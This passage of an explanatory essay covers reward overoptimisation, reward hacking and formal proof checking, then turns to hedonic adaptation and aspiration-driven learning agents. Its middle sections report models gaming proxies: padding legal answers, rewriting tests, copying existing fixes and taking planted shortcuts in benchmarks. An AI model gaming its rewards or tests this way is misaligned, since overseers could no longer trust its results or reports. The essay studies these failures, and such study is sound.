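With these numbers, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from 6, even though the proxy score rises steadily throughout. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently because log d grows more slowly than d.

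Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gold score would have kept rising if the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal effect, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training the proxy on more comparisons also helped. Penalising KL divergence did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, and only had the same effect as stopping early. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, which is mildly reassuring, although the researchers tested only those two sizes.

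One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy chose "A sponge". Out of 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy scored the tornado answer far above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it far below (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, the proxy chose a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are this erratic, and only averages over many questions follow the smooth curve.

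The pothole also shows the main limit of the design. Most people would say a sponge is the right answer, but the goal in this experiment was whatever the gold model scored highly. Gao and colleagues measured how a smaller model's scores depart from a larger one's, but not how the larger one's depart from what people want, which they acknowledge as a second source of overoptimisation. The proxies and the gold model also came from the same family and may share mistakes, so the gap between a reward model and real people could be wider than the one they found.

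### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons made a proxy more robust, but found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If C is the number of comparisons and KL the drift that developers allow, the largest possible gain in the goal grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log C and KL).

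At low drift, KL sets the limit. Once KL passes log C, optimisation can get no more information from the comparisons. The logarithm appears because C comparisons can involve at most 2C different answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with more draws. The best of a thousand draws from a bell curve averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only about 4.9.

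By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40 per cent. The rule also suggests that a developer using best-of-n can optimise harder with more data. With ten times as many comparisons, the developer can choose among three to ten times as many answers before additional answers stop helping.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied it to 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score that any amount of selection achieved. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log C accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in C. Plain log C did almost as well as the square root, at 99.0 per cent,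 and slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the peak grows very slowly with C than that it follows the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues' formula gives the best result any method could get from the comparisons, so it levels off where the older curve turns down. A real reward model can still fall short of this ceiling, and its results can get worse as optimization increases. The work also shares the older experiment's main limit, because the goal is again a model's score. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed language model had already written, and left tests with human preferences and with actual training to later work.

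### A model that sounds like a lawyer

Besides human comparisons, developers now use another AI model as a judge, or a program that checks the output, such as tests for code. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that all three methods reduce a complicated goal to a single score, so good and bad outputs can get the same score. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in ways its designer did not want. In their account, it starts when systems exaggerate surface features such as length, and more capable systems may invent reasoning to support a guessed answer, exploit a judge's blind spots, or tamper with the tests.

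In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks. The goal was a correct answer, but the proxy used as the reward measured only surface features. It was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response. It did not depend on whether the response gave the right answer, or any answer at all.

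During training, the average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 new questions, citations per response increased from 0.06 to 0.61, legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08, and length from 107 words to 193. Accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent.

Part of the cause may be a limit on response length. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response and was told to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens. The share with a proper answer line dropped from 90 to 10.9 per cent, which accounts for the entire loss of accuracy. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or ran out of room, and they note that a test with a higher limit would settle it. Either way, the proxy caused the problem, because it kept rewarding extra words up to about 308, more than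 could fit.

The trained model answered only about 35 of the 320 questions. It got 66 per cent of those right, compared with 56 per cent of the questions it answered before training. That is too few answers to tell whether its legal reasoning survived, and on a smaller set it answered five questions and got one right.

How bad the result looks depends on how unanswered questions are counted. If leaving a question unanswered is as bad as getting it wrong, only right answers matter, and the model went from getting about half the questions right to getting almost none. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 questions, the average score fell from 0.10 before training to 0.03 after it. The drop was small because the model started with nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, so its score was already close to 0.

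The experiment used one random seed and one set of weights, so its percentages may not be typical. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the proxy, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0. A bonus for correct answers would therefore have to exceed roughly 2 points before a short correct answer could score as well as a long, empty one.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

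Tests for code look harder to fool than a count of legal terms, but passing them is still a proxy for doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how a coding agent, an AI system that works through a programming task in many steps, can earn a reward without working out a repair. It can look up the original human fix, find that fix in leaked project history, change the tests, or write code that fits only the tests it can see. In the first two cases the repair may be correct, but the developers have rewarded the agent for finding an existing solution instead of for debugging, the skill they wanted to train.

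ImpossibleBench is a collection of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for the largest number in a list while the test expects the smallest. A program that follows the instructions fails, so researchers can count every pass as a hack. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports results on these tasks for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed hacking. Versions that had first gone through character training, which aims to give a model a stable set of values, still learned to hack.

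Hacking can also spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in one environment where cheating was possible, first on example solutions and then by reinforcement learning. It then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate there rose from 4 per cent before training to 41 per cent after. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3 per cent after the example solutions and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning, so most of that model's hacking came from optimising the reward. Rates were lower on a harder set of problems.

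Large commercial models take shortcuts as well. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. The agents took the shortcuts in 20.8 per cent (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6) of cases, and five of the seven did so more than half the time. Prompts that stressed valid results did not reliably reduce this. Because the shortcuts were planted, these figures would be a poor estimate for ordinary work, where there may be none. They also come from finished models, so they don't show which part of the training produced the behaviour. The leading companies have released stronger models since.

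### Proofs that a computer checks

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, one of its models found the proof on 18 October. The next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn round, and mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

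This success was one of many. On 6 October OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Picking results from thousands of attempts is strong selection, so if a reader chose the 372 most convincing arguments by eye, some would be convincing because their mistakes were hard to spot.

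Lean changes what such selection can favour. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking and rejects a proof if any step does not follow. The goal is a valid proof of the theorem, and the proxy is the kernel's acceptance, which does not depend on the proof's length, confidence or style.

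Even if a reward model gives top marks to only one bad answer in a million, a search through ten million bad answers will find about ten that get them. A proof-checking kernel without bugs accepts no invalid proofs, however many a search tries. In the terms of the tail theorems, its error has no tail to exploit, so more search can raise the score only by finding a valid proof.

These results are stronger evidence about searching hard with a reliable check at the end than about training a model on that check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for an earlier set of ten results, the model formalised each argument only after finding it. The local smoothing proof was also found first and formalised afterwards. Formalisation still gives a system many chances to find weaknesses in the kernel. For example, Anthropic's system generated 13 million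 lines of code when it formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. It was invalid, but the Lean kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

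De Moura argues that independent checkers still help, since the false proof depended on two separate bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is more sceptical, because its author knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main kernel had missed. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a later version of Lean that includes con-leche, a kernel with a mathematical proof of its consistency. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and bugs could remain in the software that runs the kernel.

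Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche, which he created, to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is one expert's experience, but it contrasts sharply with how readily agents exploit tests for code.

### The wrong theorem, or one nobody understands

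Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check that the statement is the one mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

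People would notice that slip because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally stated the theorem only for n = 4, it would be true and far easier to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof.

Such a slip is easier to miss when there is more to read. OpenAI's October release included a theorem that rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for rigging. By contrast, the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups has a statement whose meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of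 them.

Some of OpenAI's Lean files prove less than the papers they accompany. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so this is not reward hacking. But counting papers "with Lean code" would overestimate the number of verified theorems. A reader also has to check the assumptions, because a proof assistant establishes a statement only relative to the axioms and assumptions in use, as Seewoo Lee (2026) notes in *(auto)formalization, but why*.

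Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Henry Yuen, who read one of OpenAI's ten earlier results closely, complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the write-up dwelt on routine preparation and buried the key idea. There was a Lean proof, he writes, "but that doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI calls its later manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. If understanding is the goal, the number of checked proofs is a poor proxy, because it could rise quickly while understanding hardly grows.

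### Why the kernel is harder to fool than a test

Tests for code and the Lean kernel both check work automatically, so automatic checking alone doesn't explain the difference. Tests run the code on a limited set of inputs, so code can pass them and still fail on others. The kernel accepts a proof of a theorem about every whole number only if the proof covers every whole number. Mathematics can also be checked less strictly, by a program that compares only the final answer and gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation.

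An AI system with enough access can also change the proxy itself, as a coding agent does when it rewrites its tests. A system using Lean could do much the same if it could choose its own theorem or add its own axioms. The kernel's reliability is useful only if somebody else sets the statement and the permitted axioms, and the system can't change either.

Some of the failures were avoidable, because the legal questions had known answers that Sahoo and Shenk deliberately left out of the reward. A developer who wants helpful answers to ordinary questions has no list of correct answers and must learn a measure from examples, as Gao and colleagues did. That measure will be wrong about some answers, and hard optimisation tends to find them. Collecting more examples delays this, but the delay grows slowly as examples are added.

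## How people's reference points move, and what that is good for

A reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of which answers it scored earlier. People's feelings depend much more on what came before, which is why the employee's pay rise no longer pleased her a year later.

### A minimal model

Let x stand for a person's circumstances, measured in points, and b for the reference point on the same scale. The felt gain is the difference, x − b. After each period, the reference point moves a fraction a of the way towards x:

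new b = b + a × (x − b)

Suppose a is 0.5, and x has been 50 for so long that b is also 50. Then x rises to 80 and stays there.

| Period | x | b | Felt gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| 3 | 80 | 72.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 76.25 | 3.75 |

With slower adaptation, at a = 0.1, the felt gain would be 30, then 27, then 24.3. If x fell back to 50 after the reference point b had reached 80, a person adapting at a = 0.5 would feel a loss of 30, then 15, then 7.5, even though 50 once felt normal.

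To keep a felt gain of 10, x has to stay 10 above b. Each period b rises by half of that gap, so x must rise by 5 every period, from 60 to 65 to 70 and so on. By the twentieth period x would be 155, and the person would feel the same as they did at 60.

If the goal is lasting happiness, x is the proxy, and it has more than doubled without raising that happiness. If the goal is instead better circumstances, the proxy is the felt gain, which has not reflected a 95-point rise in those circumstances.

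The formula is deliberately crude. It makes everybody adapt completely in the end, to losses as fast as to gains.

### Dulled feelings and other people's pay

A felt gain can also shrink because a person becomes less sensitive. Suppose feeling equals s × (x − b), where s is sensitivity. The fall in feeling from 30 to 15 could mean that b has risen from 50 to 65, or that b is still 50 and s has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Psychologists call the second process desensitisation and distinguish it from hedonic adaptation.

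The two differ in how they respond to a further change in x. If x goes from 80 to 90, someone whose reference point has moved feels 10 points better, while someone with dulled sensitivity feels only 5 points better. If x returns to 50, the first person feels a loss of 15 and the second feels nothing. A small pay cut may still make an employee who has adapted to a good salary very upset, while someone who had stopped caring about money would barely notice it.

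Reference points move differently when people also compare themselves with others. Suppose the reference point b is the average of a person's own past level and what other people have now. If one person rises from 50 to 80 alone, the felt gain starts at 30 and settles at 15, because the half of b that depends on other people stays at 50. If everyone rises together, the felt gain starts at only 15 and fades to nothing. So comparison can reduce a felt gain, but it can also preserve part of one for as long as the person stays ahead.

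### Happiness as surprise or news

The adaptation formula is also a standard rule for learning to predict. If b is a prediction of x, then x − b is the prediction error and a is the learning rate. Several researchers have proposed that happiness depends on these prediction errors.

The neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested the idea in 2014. In one version of the experiment, people playing a phone game made 30 choices between a sure reward and a gamble, and rated their current happiness every two or three choices. Past rewards and expectations together explained the ratings, while total earnings did not, according to Rutledge (2018), in *A computational and neural model for mood dynamics*. The equation linking happiness to rewards and expectations came from people in a brain scanner, and Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness* reports that it also worked for 18,420 players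 of the phone game. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021). It mostly confirmed the results, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Blain and Rutledge draw a stronger conclusion, stated in their title, *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. All these findings concern feelings during a short game, not in the years after a pay rise.

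Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned the idea into a definition for artificial agents, leaving aside whether such agents experience anything. An agent's happiness at each step is

reward received + γ × new estimate of future rewards − old estimate,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Happiness therefore has two parts: how far the reward itself beat expectations, and how far the agent has revised its view of the future. In their example, an airline passenger receives a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed. The drink is a pleasant surprise, but the news about the future outweighs it. A passenger who had expected a crash all along would learn little from the announcement and could still be pleased about the drink.

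An agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero by this definition, however large its rewards, because good and bad luck cancel out. Daswani and Leike use this to explain the treadmill. After a big change, people's predictions are wrong until they learn to predict correctly again. The definition does not explain why some people are habitually happier than others.

Low expectations don't guarantee happiness either. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and get nothing, or lose 1 point once to reach a place that gives 2 points at every step. A pessimistic agent never moves, so it is never pleasantly surprised, and both its rewards and its happiness stay at zero. A slightly more optimistic agent moves, is unhappy for one step, and is then happy until it learns to expect the higher reward.

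Daswani and Leike's definition had an average correlation of 0.56 with the phone players' ratings. Rutledge's equation reached 0.60, but a model based only on accumulated rewards reached 0.59, so this analysis hardly favours surprise over winnings. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which made a surprise and a reward almost the same.

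In *Utility and Happiness* (2023), the economists Kimball and Willis divide happiness into elation, a short-lived response to news about how well one's life will go, and baseline mood, which depends on lasting circumstances. In their account, people value a good baseline mood much as they value health, and sometimes knowingly give it up for something else.

Kimball and Willis's news account and the adaptation formula predict different timing. If an employer announces in March that pay will rise in June, the formula predicts a felt gain in June, when x rises. The news account predicts elation in March, and little or none in June if the money arrives as promised.

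Kimball and Willis also give a reason for separating what people feel from what they value, which economists infer from choices. If the two were the same, complete adaptation would mean that people valued their spending only by how far it exceeded what they were used to, and the weight of past spending in their choices would be 1. One study they cite estimated this weight at about 0.75 from investment decisions and close to 0 from spending decisions. So even if people's feelings adapt fully, they still choose as if the level of their spending matters.

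### Happiness as a measuring instrument

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005) models happiness as a proxy for output, meaning food, health and whatever else helped people's ancestors to reproduce. Happiness guides people towards output because they choose the action they expect to make them happiest. A moving reference point looks like a defect if lasting happiness is the goal, but in this model the goal is output.

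This proxy has two limits. The brain can produce only so much happiness or misery, so happiness is bounded, here between 0 and 1. People also can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Neither limit would matter much alone. If people could detect even the smallest difference, any happiness function that rises with output would rank the options correctly, and if happiness were unbounded, a steep enough function would make every difference noticeable. Together, the limits mean that happiness should change most where it helps to distinguish the options a person actually has.

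Rayo and Becker proved that, under their assumptions, the best design for happiness is a single step. Happiness is 1 if output reaches a threshold and 0 if it falls short. When people can detect very small differences, the threshold, which is the reference point, is the output expected from the best available choice.

Suppose a forager can choose between two routes, one yielding 50 pieces of fruit on average and the other 45. Because of luck, each route's yield varies normally around its average, with a standard deviation of 10. In a rich season the averages rise to 80 and 75. The table shows the chance of reaching the threshold, which is also the expected happiness.

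| Season | Threshold | Better route | Worse route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 50% | 31% | 19 points |
| Rich | 50 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 points |
| Rich | 80 | 50% | 31% | 19 points |

With the old threshold, nearly every trip in the rich season succeeds, so the routes feel the same. Raising the threshold to 80 makes the difference between them noticeable again. The forager then brings home 30 more pieces of fruit but is still happy on only half of the trips. If people always make the best choice, their happiness on a given day depends entirely on luck.

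The best threshold depends on what predicts output. If conditions drift at random, the best predictor is last period's output, so the reference point moves all the way to that level (a = 1). Under other patterns of change, an average over a longer past predicts better, so the reference point should adapt more slowly. If neighbours face the same weather, their harvests are informative too, because they help show whether the weather caused a poor harvest. People get used to what they have and envy their neighbours because their reference points use both kinds of evidence about what was possible.

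When both kinds of evidence matter and conditions drift, the felt gain is the change in a person's own output minus the average change in other people's. Suppose an employee and her colleagues all earn 3,000 euros. Her pay rises to 3,300 and theirs to 3,600. Her felt gain is 300 − 600, a loss of 300 euros. The next year nobody's pay changes. She still earns less than they do, but her felt loss is zero because people in this model get used to other people's success as well as their own.

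Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolutionary Optimality of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, add that selection could favour people who don't foresee the adjustment. In their model, a person first makes an investment, for instance in a skill, and then faces new choices that depend on the result. The sensitive part of the happiness scale has to move to wherever the investment leads. Someone who foresaw this would expect success to feel ordinary, which could distort the decision to invest. Robson and Samuelson connect this with a study in which people expected life in California to be happier, although Californians were no more satisfied than people elsewhere.

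Kimball and Willis doubt that such expectations show a mistake. People may want California's climate for reasons other than their daily mood. If people were systematically wrong about what they wanted, those who moved should regret it on average, which could be tested.

### A scale that adjusts itself

Rayo and Becker worked out where the reference point should be but not how a brain would move it there. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) supplies a simple mechanism. A person perceives only which of several intervals an option's value falls into. Movable thresholds separate the intervals, and each threshold passed adds one step of utility. Two options in the same interval feel the same, so the person picks between them at random. Whenever an outcome lands in an interval, the thresholds on either side move a small step towards each other.

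Intervals that receive many outcomes shrink and those that receive few widen, until outcomes fall equally often in all of them. This minimises the chance of picking the worse of two options. The mechanism works without any knowledge of averages or probabilities.

Robson and colleagues simulated nine thresholds over 100,000 periods. Outcomes were at first spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the thresholds stood at 0.1, 0.2 and so on. After 20,000 periods, the average outcome rose from 0.5 to about 0.83. The thresholds moved up until they again divided the outcomes into ten equally common groups. An outcome of 0.5, once in the middle of the scale, was now in the lowest group. Average utility returned to its old level.

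The adjustment makes a person better at telling outcomes apart where this is needed and worse at it elsewhere. Outcomes of 0.81 and 0.85 used to fall in the same interval, but after the change a threshold at about 0.83 separates them. The lowest threshold is now at about 0.63, so the person can no longer tell 0.2 from 0.5. The minimal model can't produce this effect, because moving a single reference point shifts the scale without stretching any part of it.

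Average utility returns fully to its old level only if every wrong choice counts equally. If large mistakes count for more, the best arrangement puts relatively more thresholds among rare outcomes, and average utility can then return part of the way or overshoot. Robson and colleagues describe a case in which everything gets worse and average utility first falls sharply, then rises above its original level. They conclude that average happiness is an unreliable measure of national welfare. Here, better conditions are the goal and reported happiness is the proxy. Doubling every income would raise average happiness at first but leave it unchanged in the long run.

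Larger steps let the thresholds adjust faster but leave them jittery and less precise, so adaptation should be fast where conditions change often and slow where they rarely do. Because the thresholds lag behind steady change, outcomes that keep rising produce more utility than outcomes that keep falling, even if the falling ones are better throughout.

### Artificial agents that are never satisfied

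Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, propose a benefit that doesn't depend on limited perception: a moving standard can help an agent learn. They simulated agents whose task was to collect as much reward as possible, which is the goal here. The agents learned from a different signal, the proxy:

f = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it has just taken, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much the agent responds to the reward, to its expectations and to the comparison with its aspiration. For each environment, the researchers searched through more than a thousand combinations of weights to find those that led the agent to collect the most reward.

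In the first environments, an agent searched for food on a grid of 49 squares with walls, poison and traps. The food was worth 1 point per visit or per step spent on its square. The table gives the average total score for the best agent of each type when the food stayed in one place for 2,500 steps, and when it moved every 1,250 steps over a lifetime of 5,000.

| What the agent learned from | Food stays | Food moves |
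|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectations only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectations and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it keeps an agent exploring. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square yields −0.95, so the agent values squares it has visited below unvisited ones, which still have a value of 0. It keeps trying new squares until it finds the food. An agent that learns from reward alone values every empty square at 0, so it wanders back and forth.

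When the food moves, a lower estimate of the old location's value helps an agent leave it sooner. In a simpler test with four squares, the reward-only agent's estimate for the food square tended towards 100, and the agent took a long time to unlearn this after the food had gone. The estimate tended towards 5 for the agent using comparison alone and about 1 for the agent that also used expectations, so both left much sooner.

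Dubey and colleagues treat the signal f as the agent's happiness and find that the most successful agents tend to be moderately unhappy. This is partly because subtracting an aspiration from every reward lowers the signal. In one task, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose average payoffs kept drifting. The best agent started with a moderate aspiration and raised it at every step. Its happiness kept falling, but it earned 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for an agent that learned from reward alone. When the ten options were nearly equal, aspirations made the agents less happy without improving their choices.

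An aspiration can also be too low or too high. If it is below 0, an empty square is a pleasant surprise, and the agent may never look for food. If it is too high, everything seems bad and the agent explores poorly. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, one agent went back to the start after each meal. It gave the starting squares such low values that it began to avoid the food. From a square next to the food, it took three steps to reach the food instead of one. Adding expectations prevented this, and so did lowering the aspiration by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life.

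The comparison agents did well partly because their rivals explored almost at random. In a version of the ten-option task with fixed payoffs, a standard method designed for exploration earned 4,876 points, while the best agent with aspirations earned 4,796. In these simulations, dissatisfaction can therefore make up for poor exploration, but an agent that explores better can do well without it.

### Subtracting a baseline without changing the goal

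Dubey and colleagues' comparison agents learned from a lowered reward and still collected more of the real reward. This is possible because, as Daswani and Leike point out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best actions unchanged. If one action earns 82 and another 80, subtracting 50 from both leaves the first ahead by 2. The exception is a task that the agent can end early, where subtracting enough makes every further step a loss and stopping at once the best choice.

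Engineers use this property in policy-gradient learning, a family of methods that directly adjust the probabilities of a system's actions. After each action, the algorithm makes that action more likely in proportion to its reward. Many versions first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average of recent rewards, and use the result as a proxy for the goal, which is total reward.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 80, action B gives 82, and the system chooses each half the time. In the usual version with two actions, the system adds half of (reward − baseline) to its preference for A after choosing A, and subtracts half of it after choosing B. The table leaves out the learning step size, which multiplies every entry equally.

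| Baseline | Change after A | Change after B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +40 | −41 | −0.5 |
| 50 | +15 | −16 | −0.5 |
| 81 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The average is the same in every row, so the system learns to prefer B whatever the baseline. A baseline of 81 only removes the noise. In general, the baseline doesn't change the average because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. A bonus for whichever action the system takes would, on average, raise and lower each action's probability by the same amount.

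As training raises the rewards from 50 to 80, the baseline rises with them, so the average of the proxy stays near zero. This is a perfect treadmill, yet the system steadily gets better at its task. A moving reference point therefore does not necessarily make the measure diverge from the goal.

A baseline can interfere with learning if it depends on the action. If the algorithm compared A with 80 and B with 82, both changes would be zero and the system would learn nothing. The expectation term in Dubey and colleagues' formula carries a similar risk, because Q is a separate estimate for each action. Once their learning rule settles, the term effectively divides γ by 1 + w₂. With γ at 0.99 and w₂ at 1, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value instead of about nine tenths. Such an agent could learn to prefer a small reward nearby to a much larger one further off.

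Kimball and Willis prove a similar result for people. Suppose someone's happiness is the change in the value of their consumption since the last period, and they want to maximize the sum of their present and future happiness, with later periods counting for less. They would make the same choices as someone who cared about the level of consumption, because the starting level is already fixed and each later level is the starting level plus the changes since then.

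The minimal model has the same property at any speed of adaptation. If each period counts for β times as much as the one before, the sum of all felt gains is

((1 − β) × discounted sum of x − starting b) / (1 − β + aβ).

Only the sum of x depends on what the person does. With β = 0.9 and a = 0.5, a permanent rise of 30 from a fully adapted start brings a total felt gain of about 55, and a rise of 60 brings about 109. Adaptation removes most of the pleasure from both rises, but the second is still twice as good. Foresight does no harm in this case, unlike in Robson and Samuelson's model. The result assumes that life has no fixed end. Kimball and Willis note that people would otherwise have a reason to consume more just before death, because there would be no later period to feel worse by comparison.

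A person might also try to cheat by doing badly today so that tomorrow looks better. Rayo and Becker find that this works only if a point of output today raises later reference points by more than one point in total, after discounting. In the minimal model the total is exactly one before discounting, so doing badly on purpose never helps. It also doesn't help if the reference point is an honest estimate of what the person could have achieved, because slacking doesn't change that.

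A reference point matters more when an agent uses it to choose its own goals. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent could pick goals by the sum of prediction errors it expects along the way. Each estimate of future value enters this sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so nearly everything cancels and the result is

true value of pursuing the goal − current estimate of that value.

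While the estimate is held fixed, maximizing this difference also maximizes the true value, so the agent pursues its present goal efficiently. Once the estimate is correct, the difference is zero. An agent that has learned to solve a maze therefore loses interest and looks for something it can't yet do, while an ordinary reward-seeking agent would keep collecting the prize. Gershman considers this an advantage because the aim is an agent that masters many goals, but it would be a failure for a designer who wanted the agent to keep collecting the prize.

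Gershman argues that such an agent would be hard to corrupt through self-deception. If it declared everything rewarding, its expectations would rise to match and the errors would vanish. The proposal also fits evidence that people prefer rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising payments add up to less. It is a theory of how goals might arise, supported by earlier findings in psychology, but it does not yet demonstrate that agents built this way do better.

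### Does evolution explain the treadmill?

Rayo and Becker wanted to explain why adaptation exists, not just observe that the nervous system adjusts to whatever stays the same. In their model, happiness has limited range and precision, so a reference point that moves with a person's opportunities leads to better choices. The model also explains habit and envy with one principle. But Rayo and Becker study only the end point of natural selection and assume that it found the best design for hunter-gatherers. Robson and colleagues make the same assumption. They call their method "reverse engineering" because they look for a simple rule that reaches an arrangement already known to be best.

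The existence of the treadmill doesn't show which explanation is right, because too many of them predict it. It could sharpen perception, as in the models with limited precision, or encourage exploration, as in Dubey and colleagues' simulations. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness* (2004), an earlier version of their work, Rayo and Becker list three more functions that psychologists had suggested: protecting people from the damage of long-lasting strong emotion, making them more sensitive to changes nearby, and stopping them from wasting effort on what they can't change. The models are also flexible. Robson and colleagues' thresholds can produce full, partial or excessive adaptation, depending on which mistakes matter most and how outcomes are distributed.

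Predictions that do more than restate the treadmill are better evidence. Rayo and Becker's most distinctive prediction is that a neighbour's success hurts at first and then stops hurting, so neighbours' past income should raise happiness even though their present income lowers it. They argue that existing surveys support this. Suppose a point of neighbours' present income raises the reference point by 0.9, and a point of one's own past income raises it by 0.6. The weights can't add up to more than 1 unless a general rise in income makes everybody less happy, so a point of neighbours' past income must lower the reference point by at least 0.5, which would raise happiness. This is an inference from other estimates, and measuring the effect directly would be a stronger test.

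Robson and colleagues' trade-off between speed and accuracy leads to another testable prediction, which is that people should adapt faster in areas of life that change more often. Their examples are a new home, which can take years to get used to, and a poker game for pennies, which takes far less time. These fit the prediction but don't test it. A proper test would measure how quickly different circumstances change and whether people adapt faster to those that change more quickly.

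Even a successful test would not show that the signal people use to compare options is the happiness they feel. The models establish that such a signal should adjust to the options available, but they assume that it is happiness, or close to it. Robson and colleagues note that dopamine neurons, which respond when a reward exceeds expectations, do not directly reflect how much someone enjoys it. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that they blurred the difference between liking (enjoying something) and wanting (being driven to seek it). Natural selection could have produced a comparison signal that resets quickly without making enjoyment fade at the same rate.

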